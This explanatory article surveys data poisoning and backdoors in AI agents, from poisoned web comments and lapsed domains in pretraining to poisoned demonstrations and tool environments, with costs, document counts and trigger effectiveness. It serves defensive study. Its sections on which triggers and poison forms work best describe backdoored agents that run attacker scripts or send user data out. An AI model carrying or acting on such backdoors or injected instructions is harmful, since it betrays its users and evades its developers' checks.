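# Data governance and resistance to data manipulation in AI agents

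## The data an agent learns from and acts on

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over many steps. A language model chooses each step, and tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service carry it out. Data governance for an agent means the rules, records and technical controls that determine which data may enter the system, who may change that data, and what the data may influence. During training, text and examples set the model's internal parameters, called weights. Once deployed, the agent reads documents, messages and web pages and acts on them. Anyone who can add to or alter the training data or the material the agent reads may be able to change what it does without touching its code. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering data so that a system that learns from it or relies on it behaves as the attacker wants.

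Definitions of "agent" vary in emphasis. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) emphasizes planning and acting in the outside world with little or no human oversight, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives more attention to the tools that developers supply, such as memory, a computer interface and a browser. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a loop that is useful for questions about data, in which software acts on the model's output and returns the result to the model as new input. Because of this loop, a bad input at an early step can still affect much later ones.

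A hypothetical pump manufacturer builds a purchasing agent but writes almost none of the data the agent learns from or acts on. The manufacturer starts with a base model that another company trained, mostly on web text. It buys several thousand demonstrations of experienced buyers working through orders on screen, and adds recordings of a stronger commercial model doing similar jobs on supplier websites. Once deployed, the agent reads the catalogues, price lists and contracts that suppliers send, keeps a memory of past dealings, and can place orders up to a fixed sum.

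### Data that ends up in the weights

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, most of it from the public web. Vassilev and colleagues quote an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is more than any team reads. Anyone who publishes a web page may contribute to the corpus, and so may people who own no page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines public discussion interfaces, through which a stranger can add text to someone else's site. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, so whoever buys a lapsed domain on the list can swap in new material. Published text may still never reach the model, because crawlers miss pages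 and curation discards many of those they find.

Post-training is all training after pretraining. It often begins with demonstrations, which are worked examples of a task that the model learns to imitate. In the purchasing case, the experienced buyers wrote the demonstrations, but the vendor also selects and edits them, and someone with access to the vendor's storage can alter the files afterwards. *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, treats data in storage, in transit and at the supplier as separate points of entry, and adds that an insider could use several of them.

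A trajectory is a recorded sequence of an agent's observations and actions. When a developer trains one model on another's trajectories or outputs, the model that produced them is the teacher and the model being trained is the student. The manufacturer's recordings of the commercial model are trajectories. The people who write to this data include the teacher's developer and the owner of every website and tool the teacher used during the recording. A supplier who plants content on a product page so that the teacher makes a bad choice alters the student's training data without having access to it, which is called environment poisoning.

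Preference labels record which of two answers a person liked better. A developer can train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the agent towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Vassilev and colleagues observe that developers may deliberately use a large number of participants for this work, so each person contributes only a small part of the data.

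In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by attempting tasks rather than imitating examples. An environment supplies the tasks and responds to the agent's actions, and a grader, either a program or another model, scores the result. Whoever writes the grader decides which behaviour the training strengthens, and there may be no bad example in the data for an inspector to find. If the manufacturer's grader rewarded low unit prices and ignored delivery charges, the agent would increasingly favour suppliers with low unit prices and high delivery charges. An attacker with access to the grader could cause this deliberately.

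Developers also use models to write practice tasks and answers and to rewrite documents. The writer of this data is nominally the person who wrote the prompt, but anyone who could influence the generating model could also shape the data indirectly. People also publish model-written text on the web, and some of it ends up in pretraining data without a label.

It is debatable how exposed the later stages are. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training data as usually private and safe, and focuses on the web. But the agent built for the paper's experiment suggests that post-training data may be more exposed than that. It learned from a published set of human preferences and practised on published shell tasks in an open-source training environment, all made by other people. A large commercial developer may well keep more of this work in-house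 than the experiment did, but the pump manufacturer does not.

A bad entry at any of these stages affects the model for as long as the model exists, because deleting the record from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Vassilev and colleagues, writing about personal data, describe two ways to remove a record's influence. A developer can retrain from scratch or from an earlier saved copy, which is exact but expensive, or adjust the weights approximately, which costs less but gives a weaker guarantee. The manufacturer cannot repeat the pretraining of its base model, so it inherits the effects of any bad entries in the pretraining data, as does every other firm that built on the same model.

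### Data the agent reads at work

Operational data is whatever an agent reads or stores while working, including retrieved documents, tool outputs, memories, tool descriptions, and messages from people or other agents. It can affect the agent's behavior without a training run. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses here to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. They compare this to the flaw that has let attackers slip commands into databases for decades. Attackers exploit it in agents through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads while doing a task for someone else. For example, a supplier's catalogue might contain a line of text meant for the purchasing agent rather than human buyers.

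How long the bad text can affect the agent depends on where it enters. Text from a web page, a tool's reply or another agent's message normally leaves the agent's context when the session ends. A document in the manufacturer's searchable store stays until somebody removes it, and can affect every order for which the search software retrieves it. OWASP's guide concludes that such a store needs the same controls as training data because it also steers the model.

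Memory also lasts until it is deleted, and the agent itself writes it. A supplier with no access to the memory can still get a claim into it by putting the claim in a document that the agent reads and summarises for later use. Tool descriptions, the short texts from which a model learns what a tool is for, belong to the tool's supplier and stay in force until someone changes or removes the tool. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool may also behave well during inspection and change after deployment.

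One review covers 98 sources and 284 distinct attacks on agents, and it records where an attacker inserts something separately from what later triggers it. Of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval stores, 31 take effect when the agent retrieves or recalls the stored content. These counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, so they are weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. Still, they are a reason to doubt any check that runs only when a document arrives.

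Operational data can also become training data, since some developers keep training a model on data from its own use. If the manufacturer fine-tuned its agent on last year's order logs, text that would otherwise have lasted only one session could affect the model's weights.

### Backdoors and triggers

Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" only for attacks on training, whereas OWASP also includes data that a model reads in its prompt. The wider sense fits agents better, since a false entry in an agent's memory can lead to the same wrong order as one in a training set. However, it obscures a difference in repair, because deleting the false entry may be enough to fix the memory but will not fix weights already trained on it.

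Some poisoning spoils behaviour on ordinary inputs, and ordinary testing has a fair chance of catching it. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, the particular text or circumstance that activates it. Backdoors are harder to catch because testers mostly try normal cases, and nobody can find a backdoor by reading the model's weights as they might by reading source code. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the system does what the attacker wanted, and the task success rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly. A well-made backdoor leaves the task success rate unchanged.

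A backdoor's trigger can be ordinary text. One backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining text alone responded to text of a kind that arises naturally on a chosen target's machines, so the attacker need not send anything once the agent is in service. The glossary in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy requires a trigger to be rare in the normal operating environment so as not to raise suspicion, but text like this can be rare across all users and still common for the victim. For the purchasing agent, the name of a component it orders every month could be the trigger.

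### Four questions about a record

Suppose a supplier sends the manufacturer a digitally signed price list. Asking whether the list is "trustworthy" enough for the agent to use means asking four separate questions.

1. Is the data from whom it claims to be from?
2. Is it unchanged since then?
3. Is it true?
4. Is it safe to learn from or act on?

Data provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who made it and what they or others did to it. Data lineage is the part of that record that links each dataset and model to its source data. Data integrity means that nobody has changed the data without authorisation. A valid signature on a supplier's price list for bearings is good evidence of the file's provenance and integrity, but it is not evidence that the supplier has the bearings in stock or that the file is free of instructions aimed at the agent.

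Accurate data can also be unsafe. A catalogue can list every price correctly and still contain a hidden instruction. A demonstration can accurately record a real purchase and still teach the agent to skip the second quote. Conversely, a false statement about a product the manufacturer never buys may do no harm. Screening for quality does not ensure safety, because samples can look benign, pass an inspection of their content and still undermine a model's safety training. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) focuses on this problem.

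Some writers use "integrity" more broadly. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, starts with unauthorised modification and then extends the term to cover accuracy. Accuracy is a reasonable thing to want from a system, but including it in the definition can cause problems, because a checksum can show that a file has not changed but not that it was correct to begin with.

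In May 2026, attackers compromised 42 packages of TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious versions in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). According to GitLab's advisory, the attackers took a login token from the build system's memory and used it to publish credential-stealing code under a trusted identity. The security company Snyk counts 169 affected packages in the wider wave and reports that the malicious versions carried valid attestations, which are signed statements, sometimes produced by hardware, that a given process ran on given data. By Snyk's account, users could not have distinguished the malicious packages from legitimate ones by checking provenance.

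The attestations in that case followed SLSA, a framework of security levels for software supply chains. According to its draft specification, SLSA also has no control that directly stops a producer who turns malicious, so users need some other reason for trust, such as many active reviewers or a producer with a reputation to lose. TanStack ships code, not training data, but the manufacturer is in much the same position with its demonstration vendor. It can verify that the files came from the vendor and arrived intact, but that check doesn't show what a dishonest contractor, or an intruder in the vendor's systems, put into them beforehand.

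### What more sources do

One response is to avoid relying on a single supplier of data. The Schneier on Security essay recommends diverse input channels so that one can check another. This can work well for factual claims. If one distributor's document gives a false list price for a bearing and four others give the right one, the agent or a human reviewer can see the conflict. In training, correct statements elsewhere in the corpus can offset a false one. But the benefit depends on the sources being independent, and five distributors who copied the same manufacturer's sheet amount to one source.

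Each new source also adds people who can write to the agent's data. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the large attack surface partly to scale and the diversity of web sources. OWASP's guide describes the same trade-off in federated learning, where many organisations train one model without pooling their data. The variety of data may grow, but so does the number of participants who might be malicious. As a made-up example, suppose each source has a 2% chance of compromise, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of *n* sources is compromised is then 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 10% for five sources and 45% for thirty.

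Whether the extra exposure matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants the agent to believe a false price has to outweigh the sources that give the true one. Planting a backdoor is easier because the other sources contain nothing that contradicts the trigger. One weak source can be enough, and dilution is a poor defence when Hu and colleagues needed no more than a tenth of a percent of the pretraining text. The manufacturer can compare five quotes for a bearing, but it has no similar check on a habit the agent learns from only one vendor's demonstrations.

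Variety also makes the data an agent reads at work harder to handle. Supplier documents arrive as spreadsheets, scanned contracts, web pages and emails. Each format needs its own software to extract the text, and text can be hidden in different places in each. The documents also deserve different degrees of trust. A countersigned contract and an anonymous product review may both reach the model as text in the same input, so the surrounding software has to keep track of which is which.

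## Poisoned web text in pretraining data

Text planted on a web page has to get through several steps before it can affect an agent. A crawler, software that copies web pages in bulk, has to visit the page. The planted text has to remain after other software extracts the page's plain text, and the resulting document has to pass the developer's filters. The model then has to learn the planted behaviour during pretraining and keep it through post-training. Researchers have measured most of these steps, but different teams measured different steps and used different kinds of planted text, so any estimate for the whole process involves some guesswork.

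### Buying and editing known sources

For years, most research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined how an attacker could get chosen content into a dataset in the first place. They found two methods that would have worked on popular datasets of the time.

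The first is to buy lapsed domains. The researchers studied ten datasets that were lists of web addresses, mostly of images with captions. They looked up each domain in May and August 2022 and checked which of the lapsed ones were for sale. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections. $1,000 would have been enough to control at least 0.02% of the images in any of the ten datasets, and 0.79% in the most exposed one. Older lists were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. The buyer could replace an image but not its caption, which is stored in the list itself.

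The second method is to edit a page just before someone copies it. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, so a bad edit made at a random time will probably be gone before a snapshot captures it. However, the official snapshot process went through the articles in a fixed and documented order. An attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a given article and make the edit shortly before. Even if editors then reverted the change, the snapshot would still contain it.

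The share of a modern corpus that this second method could reach is less clear. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate from Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, and convert this to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. The converted figure looks too high. It implies that Wikipedia supplies about 4% of Dolma (0.27 ÷ 6.5), whereas Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a later version. The first share is of tokens and the second is of documents, but Wikipedia articles would have to be about sixty times as long as the average document for the two to agree.

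Both methods are fairly easy to defend against. The publisher of a list can include a fingerprint of each file so that developers can tell when the content has changed, and the publishers of six of the ten datasets did this after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. But harmless changes, such as resizing an image, also alter the fingerprint. Someone taking a snapshot can visit pages in random order or wait before including new edits. In 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack of either kind on a web-scale dataset.

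### From a comment box into a corpus

With a broad crawl of the web, an attacker can't know in advance which pages a developer will use. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted on somebody else's site ends up in such a corpus. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

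(The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

The first factor is the share of pages on which an attacker could place a comment. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 archive of Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second factor, they took saved copies of pages with comments and replaced the real comments with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. The extraction software kept 71.9% of these pairs. The researchers then ran the pages through the published filters for Dolma 3. Rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8% of the pages, an English-language check passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three.

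The filters cause most of the loss. They evaluate each page as a whole, so the comment itself has little effect on whether the page passes. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier attempts had survived, but survival did not rise significantly. An attacker would probably gain more from choosing better pages than from writing better comments.

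The 0.13% figure can be misleadingly low or high. It includes pages with no comment section, which an automated script can skip with almost no effort. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. But the 3.4% counts pages that display comments, and many of those won't accept one from a stranger. In a separate tally of comment platforms, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages (23%) had a form that works without an account. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments. Graf and colleagues posted only to their own local copies of WordPress, to avoid harming real sites, and they acknowledge that protections on live servers could lower the true number.

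Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3 is smaller than 0.13% of Common Crawl. This comparison only applies to an attacker who tries to poison every page in the crawl, so the 0.13% is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

Advertising, which places content on pages the advertiser doesn't own, failed as another way to insert poisoned text, for a reason unrelated to security. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before any scripts run, when an advert is usually an empty slot. Of more than a million slots examined, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advert. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser so that the adverts would appear. Three-quarters of the slots filled with frames that the browser isolates from the surrounding page, which keeps their content out of the extracted text. About 6% contained readable text, but all of it was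 topic links generated by Google or stray code. The study left out sponsored articles, which a site's owner approves and which appear as ordinary text.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages that had already passed the filters. Random characters, of the kind used to plant gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents. When the planted text paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the content of the answer survived in 70.0% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore protects well against some backdoors, because it removes most odd strings, but it does little to stop false claims written in plain English.

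### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure poisoning attacks as a percentage of the training data. This implied that larger models are safer, because they train on more text and most attackers couldn't plant enough to make up 0.1% of a huge corpus. Souly and colleagues tested this implication by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and datasets grew.

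The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, at four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the researchers repeated each combination with three random seeds. Each poisoned document was a snippet of ordinary text followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers counted the backdoor as successful if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

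The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The test measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 is enough to make the output noticeably garbled, and the backdoored models went above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. One plausible explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution.

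Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. As with the first behaviour, the number of poisoned examples the model had seen predicted success better than their percentage did. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many fell in the same training batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, however many examples each update contains. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples was again the better predictor when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

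These experiments did not test deployed agents. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training. They did not test whether the gibberish behaviour would survive realistic post-training. They found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They left open whether more complex behaviour, including harmful actions by agents, would need more poisoned documents.

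### From gibberish to commands

Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, with poison making up 0.1% of the text. They turned each model into a command-line agent through three stages of clean post-training: fine-tuning on examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning on shell tasks. The backdoor was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so one memorised command can do different things to the victim's machine later.

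The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was a naturally occurring one, any file path containing a particular company's name. The table gives the attack success rate after all post-training, averaged over three seeds. In the "32 attempts" columns, the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once.

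| Model size | Ordinary path, 32 attempts | Ordinary path, single attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues justify the 32 attempts by noting that a deployed agent meets a trigger over many turns and many users, and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for a path that appears in an agent's work every day. For a string that the agent reads once on a web page, the single-attempt figure of 1.8% is more informative.

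The gap between the two triggers may also come partly from the test prompts. The ordinary paths appeared in requests to set up a system, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare string appeared next to unrelated shell tasks, and the researchers had deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. The poisoned models' controls without a trigger also used ordinary shell tasks. A useful additional test would measure how often a poisoned model issues the attacker's command when a setup request contains another company's path.

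The results also varied a lot between seeds. Three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary path had success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%. Despite this variation, models trained without poison never issued the command, and poisoned models almost never issued it without the trigger. The poison did not hurt ordinary performance. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

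### Declarations and demonstrations

Hu and colleagues wrote their poisoned documents in two forms, demonstrations and declarations. A demonstration is a fake transcript in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. A declaration describes the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about how some system works, such as in a note about a routine software fix. Earlier work on pretraining had mostly used demonstrations because they resemble what the agent will see in use.

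Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. At 4 billion parameters, with the ordinary path and 32 attempts, declarations succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and demonstrations on 3.2%. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%. Declarations are also harder to screen out of a corpus, because a sentence in a technical note lacks the markers that a filter can search for in a fake transcript.

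The researchers' explanation is that a demonstration teaches a pattern of response, whereas a declaration teaches something closer to a belief. Post-training supplies thousands of clean conversations, which can overwrite a pattern of response. But nothing in those conversations contradicts the planted fact, so the agent, which also learns to use its tools in post-training, can still draw on that fact when choosing a command. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but the explanation fits how the attack's success rate changed during training. With the ordinary path, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate was 30.2% straight after pretraining, when it had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests, and 92.0% after the first stage of clean fine-tuning. Learning the format made the agent useful and also let the backdoor work. The rate then barely changed, at 91.3% after preference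 training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

Clean post-training is therefore a poor safeguard against this kind of backdoor, at least in models of this size. Post-training could also add further backdoors if its data included poisoned trajectories. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run than to rely on a clean corpus.

### How many pages an attacker would have to reach

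Hu and colleagues' results show that Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents, sometimes taken as the number needed for any backdoor, does not apply to agent actions. Hu and colleagues equate 0.01% of their corpus with 50,000 documents, so the 0.1% used for their main results is about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times Souly and colleagues' figure.

Some of that difference disappears when the comparison is in tokens. Hu and colleagues' half a million documents totaled 100 million tokens, or about 200 each, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents therefore contained 420,000 tokens, close to the 500,000 in Hu and colleagues' run with 2,500 documents. Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model reliably produced gibberish after training on that amount of poisoned text. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's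 command on 1.4% of prompts over 32 attempts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. That result comes from one run, which used the rare string as the trigger. Their five runs with 250 documents, covering both triggers, gave 0.0%.

Nobody knows yet how many documents the more dangerous trigger requires. Hu and colleagues tested the ordinary path at 4 billion parameters with 250 documents and with about 500,000, but nothing in between, so the threshold could be far below 500,000. In smaller models, 2,500 documents had no effect after post-training.

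It is also unclear whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters for agent actions. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, success over 32 attempts was 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which trained on 40 billion tokens, and 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, which trained on 100 billion. This suggests that dilution does matter for a harder behaviour, although each figure comes from one run and results vary widely between seeds. In a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be about 55 million documents of 200 tokens each, whereas half a million would still be enough if the number is what matters.

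Dividing these numbers by Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate gives a rough estimate of how much an attacker who relies on comments would have to post. The last column excludes pages without comments and divides by the 4% chance (3.95% before rounding) that a posted comment reaches the corpus.

| Documents in the corpus | Result in the experiment | Pages to attempt | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
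| 250 | Gibberish backdoor in models up to 13 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) | About 190,000 | About 6,300 |
| 2,500 | Attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts, rare string, one run (Hu and colleagues) | About 1.9 million | About 63,000 |
| 500,000 | Attacker's command on 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary path, 10.5% with a rare string (Hu and colleagues) | About 380 million | About 13 million |

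People who already send comment spam could easily post a few thousand comments, but getting thirteen million past moderators would take a large campaign that somebody would probably notice.

The table is only illustrative, however, because it combines experiments that don't fit together well. The comments in the inclusion study were about 40 words long and sat among other text on a page. The poisoned documents in the other two studies were longer and entirely the attacker's work, and the researchers added them directly to the training data, without a crawler or filter. A quality filter would probably remove documents of mostly random tokens more often than fluent comments, and rewriting would remove nearly all of the gibberish. Declarations in fluent prose might survive more often than the table assumes. The figures for comments also don't apply to pages that attackers publish on their own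 sites.

### Whether larger models are safer

Findings differ on whether the effects of poisoning survive post-training better in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often a model gave higher probability to an answer favouring the planted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. With poison at 0.1% of tokens, pretraining shifted the preference by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of that shift, or 40%, and the largest kept 2.6, or 14%. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor was stronger after post-training in larger models.

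The two teams planted different things, which may explain most of the difference in their results. A preference between companies shows up in ordinary conversation, so when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary chat and safety examples, they were training the same kind of output that carried the preference. If the clean data never contains a backdoor's trigger, post-training does not train the model against the backdoor, and a larger model may be better at retaining a rare association.

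The form of the poison could matter too. Graf and colleagues planted questions and answers, which are closer to demonstrations than to declarations, and demonstrations also mostly faded in Hu and colleagues' agents. Some of the apparent forgetting may come from a change in test format, because Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of its own poison but tested the fine-tuned models in a chat format. This change would not by itself explain why larger models forget more.

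The amount of poison can't explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues poisoned a fixed percentage of the text and gave larger models proportionally more of it, so their largest model saw about 20 times as much poison as the smallest, yet kept less of the effect. Counting 32 attempts doesn't explain the disagreement either, because the single-attempt rates in Hu and colleagues' experiment also rose steeply with model size.

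Hu and colleagues' trend, however, comes from models that all trained on the same 100 billion tokens, whereas developers normally give a larger model more data. When the team scaled the corpus to model size and planted 50,000 documents with the rare string, the attack's success rate was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. These results, from one run at each size, show no trend in either direction. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which are orders of magnitude larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three small models, and Souly and colleagues describe the earlier findings on persistence as inconclusive. The safest conclusion is that developers can't count on size to remove a triggered backdoor, and that the evidence for concern about planted opinions in large models is weaker after fine-tuning than before it.

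### Campaigns on the real web

Researchers planted all of these backdoors in their own models. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case in which a dormant implant was triggered and led to widespread destructive action by agents. He warns against treating laboratory results for the separate steps as an observed campaign. The lack of known cases is somewhat reassuring, but less so than for most crimes, because a model with an untriggered backdoor looks normal.

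Better evidence exists for a slower and less precise kind of influence, in which governments publish large amounts of text and models learn from it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb corpora for state media. In English, state media's share of pages is small and fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, but the portion of those state media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% to 93%. Part of the rise came around 2016, when controlled outlets more than doubled their pages. The sharper rise after mid-2024 came because many independent broadcasters blocked crawlers while most controlled outlets did not. These figures apply 2025 labels to every year, but the 2022 labels give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. Publishers may have good reasons to withdraw their work from training data, but doing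 so leaves state-controlled outlets with a larger share of the remaining news.

Smaller languages are more exposed. State media make up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in FineWeb's multilingual corpus. In both languages, controlled outlets supply more than half of the state media. Graf and colleagues expect poisoning to be easier in languages with little text online, because an attacker can contribute a large share of that text with less material.

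This material may change models through training, separately from any effect on answers through retrieval. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies, including searches of open corpora, pretraining experiments and audits of commercial models. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the experiments, further pretraining on media coordinated by the Chinese state made models more favourable to the Chinese government. This is direct evidence of an effect through training in the models the researchers trained themselves. The audit across countries found that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Waight and colleagues note that this result is a correlation, so other differences between languages might contribute to it.

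Li and colleagues tested retrieval by giving models documents about territorial disputes. When the documents came from one country's state media, the models' answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the documents were written in English for foreign readers. Unlike an effect of training, this shift ends when the documents are removed.

The distinction between training and live search matters for the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages and that some observers suspect of trying to influence chatbots. A chatbot that repeats one of the network's stories may have just found it through a live search. To show an effect through training, a researcher would have to get the same claim from the model with search switched off, and then rule out other sources, since the network republishes material from other outlets. The most convincing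 test would compare two models trained with and without the network's pages, but outsiders can't run that test on a commercial model. Developers have some reason to act before the evidence is complete. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language training data by topic, and cites state-sponsored manipulation of the web and Russian laws that suppress opposing views as reasons.

These cases differ somewhat from the attacks in the experiments. State media mostly aim at human readers, and their influence on a model may be an unplanned side effect. That influence also has no trigger, so an auditor can find it by asking the model ordinary questions.

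In protest poisoning, some artists and site owners deliberately feed corrupted material to crawlers because they object to companies training on their work without permission. Their aim is usually just to make the data useless. If the material is gibberish, the filtering and rewriting results suggest that most of it will never reach a model trained on carefully processed text. False statements in fluent prose would be harder to remove and could also mislead people who read the page.

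## Poisoned demonstrations, environments and feedback

Hu and colleagues added about half a million documents to an agent's pretraining text to make the agent reliably issue a command. An attacker who can add documents to the post-training data may need far fewer, because these datasets are much smaller and the agent learns to imitate their contents directly.

### How developers collect trajectories

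Demonstrations from skilled people are expensive, so developers often have a strong model produce them instead. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this for web agents with a published method called NNetNav. Hundreds of copies of the strong model, called the teacher, explore websites without a set task, each with a different personality. Every four steps, up to a limit of 40, another copy reads a summary of the explorer's steps and writes a goal that those steps could have served. A further copy scores how well the steps fit the goal. The developer then fine-tunes a smaller student model on the high-scoring recordings.

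For agents that use tools, the researchers had the teacher model attempt predefined tasks with a simulated customer and kept only the recordings in which it succeeded.

Outsiders can affect this process through the stored recordings, the student's base model, and the websites and tools that the teacher uses. Labelling and scoring don't protect against this, because they only check that the steps make sense for the goal or that the task succeeded. If the purchasing agent's teacher sent the manufacturer's account details to a stranger and then placed the right order, the recording could still score well.

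### A hundred bad recordings

Boisvert and colleagues tested these entry points on two benchmarks. τ-Bench tests agents that use tools to serve retail or airline customers, and WebArena tests agents that browse websites. In the main experiments, the attacker wanted the agent to send the user's personal details or goal to an outside server when a trigger appeared. The table gives the attack success rates.

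| Entry point | Tool use (τ-Bench) | Web browsing (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recordings added to the training data | 0% with 40, 1.02% with 80, 97.13% with 100 | First above zero with 225, 99.1% with 454 |
| Backdoored base model, after clean fine-tuning | Above 90% | 100% |
| Poisoned website or tool | 100% (17% before fine-tuning) | 91.65% (41% before fine-tuning) |

The jump between 80 and 100 recordings makes it hard to set a safe limit. A developer who tested 80 poisoned recordings would find almost no effect, but 20 more would give the attacker near-complete control over the triggered behaviour.

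It is unclear whether the attack's success depends on the number or the percentage of poisoned samples. The tool-use dataset had 4,000 clean samples and the web dataset about 45,000. Neither measure alone predicts the results. A poisoning rate of 1% gave the attack no success in tool use but a 99.1% success rate in browsing, while 100 poisoned samples were plenty in tool use and 225 were barely enough in browsing. The researchers varied the amount of poison but kept the clean data fixed, so the number and percentage rose together and their effects can't be separated within either benchmark.

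Ordinary-looking triggers worked much better than odd ones. With 5% poison in the web setting, a trigger that resembled normal accessibility text worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Hu and colleagues also found that an ordinary file path was far more effective than a rare string. An attacker therefore has little reason to use the odd strings that are easiest to notice.

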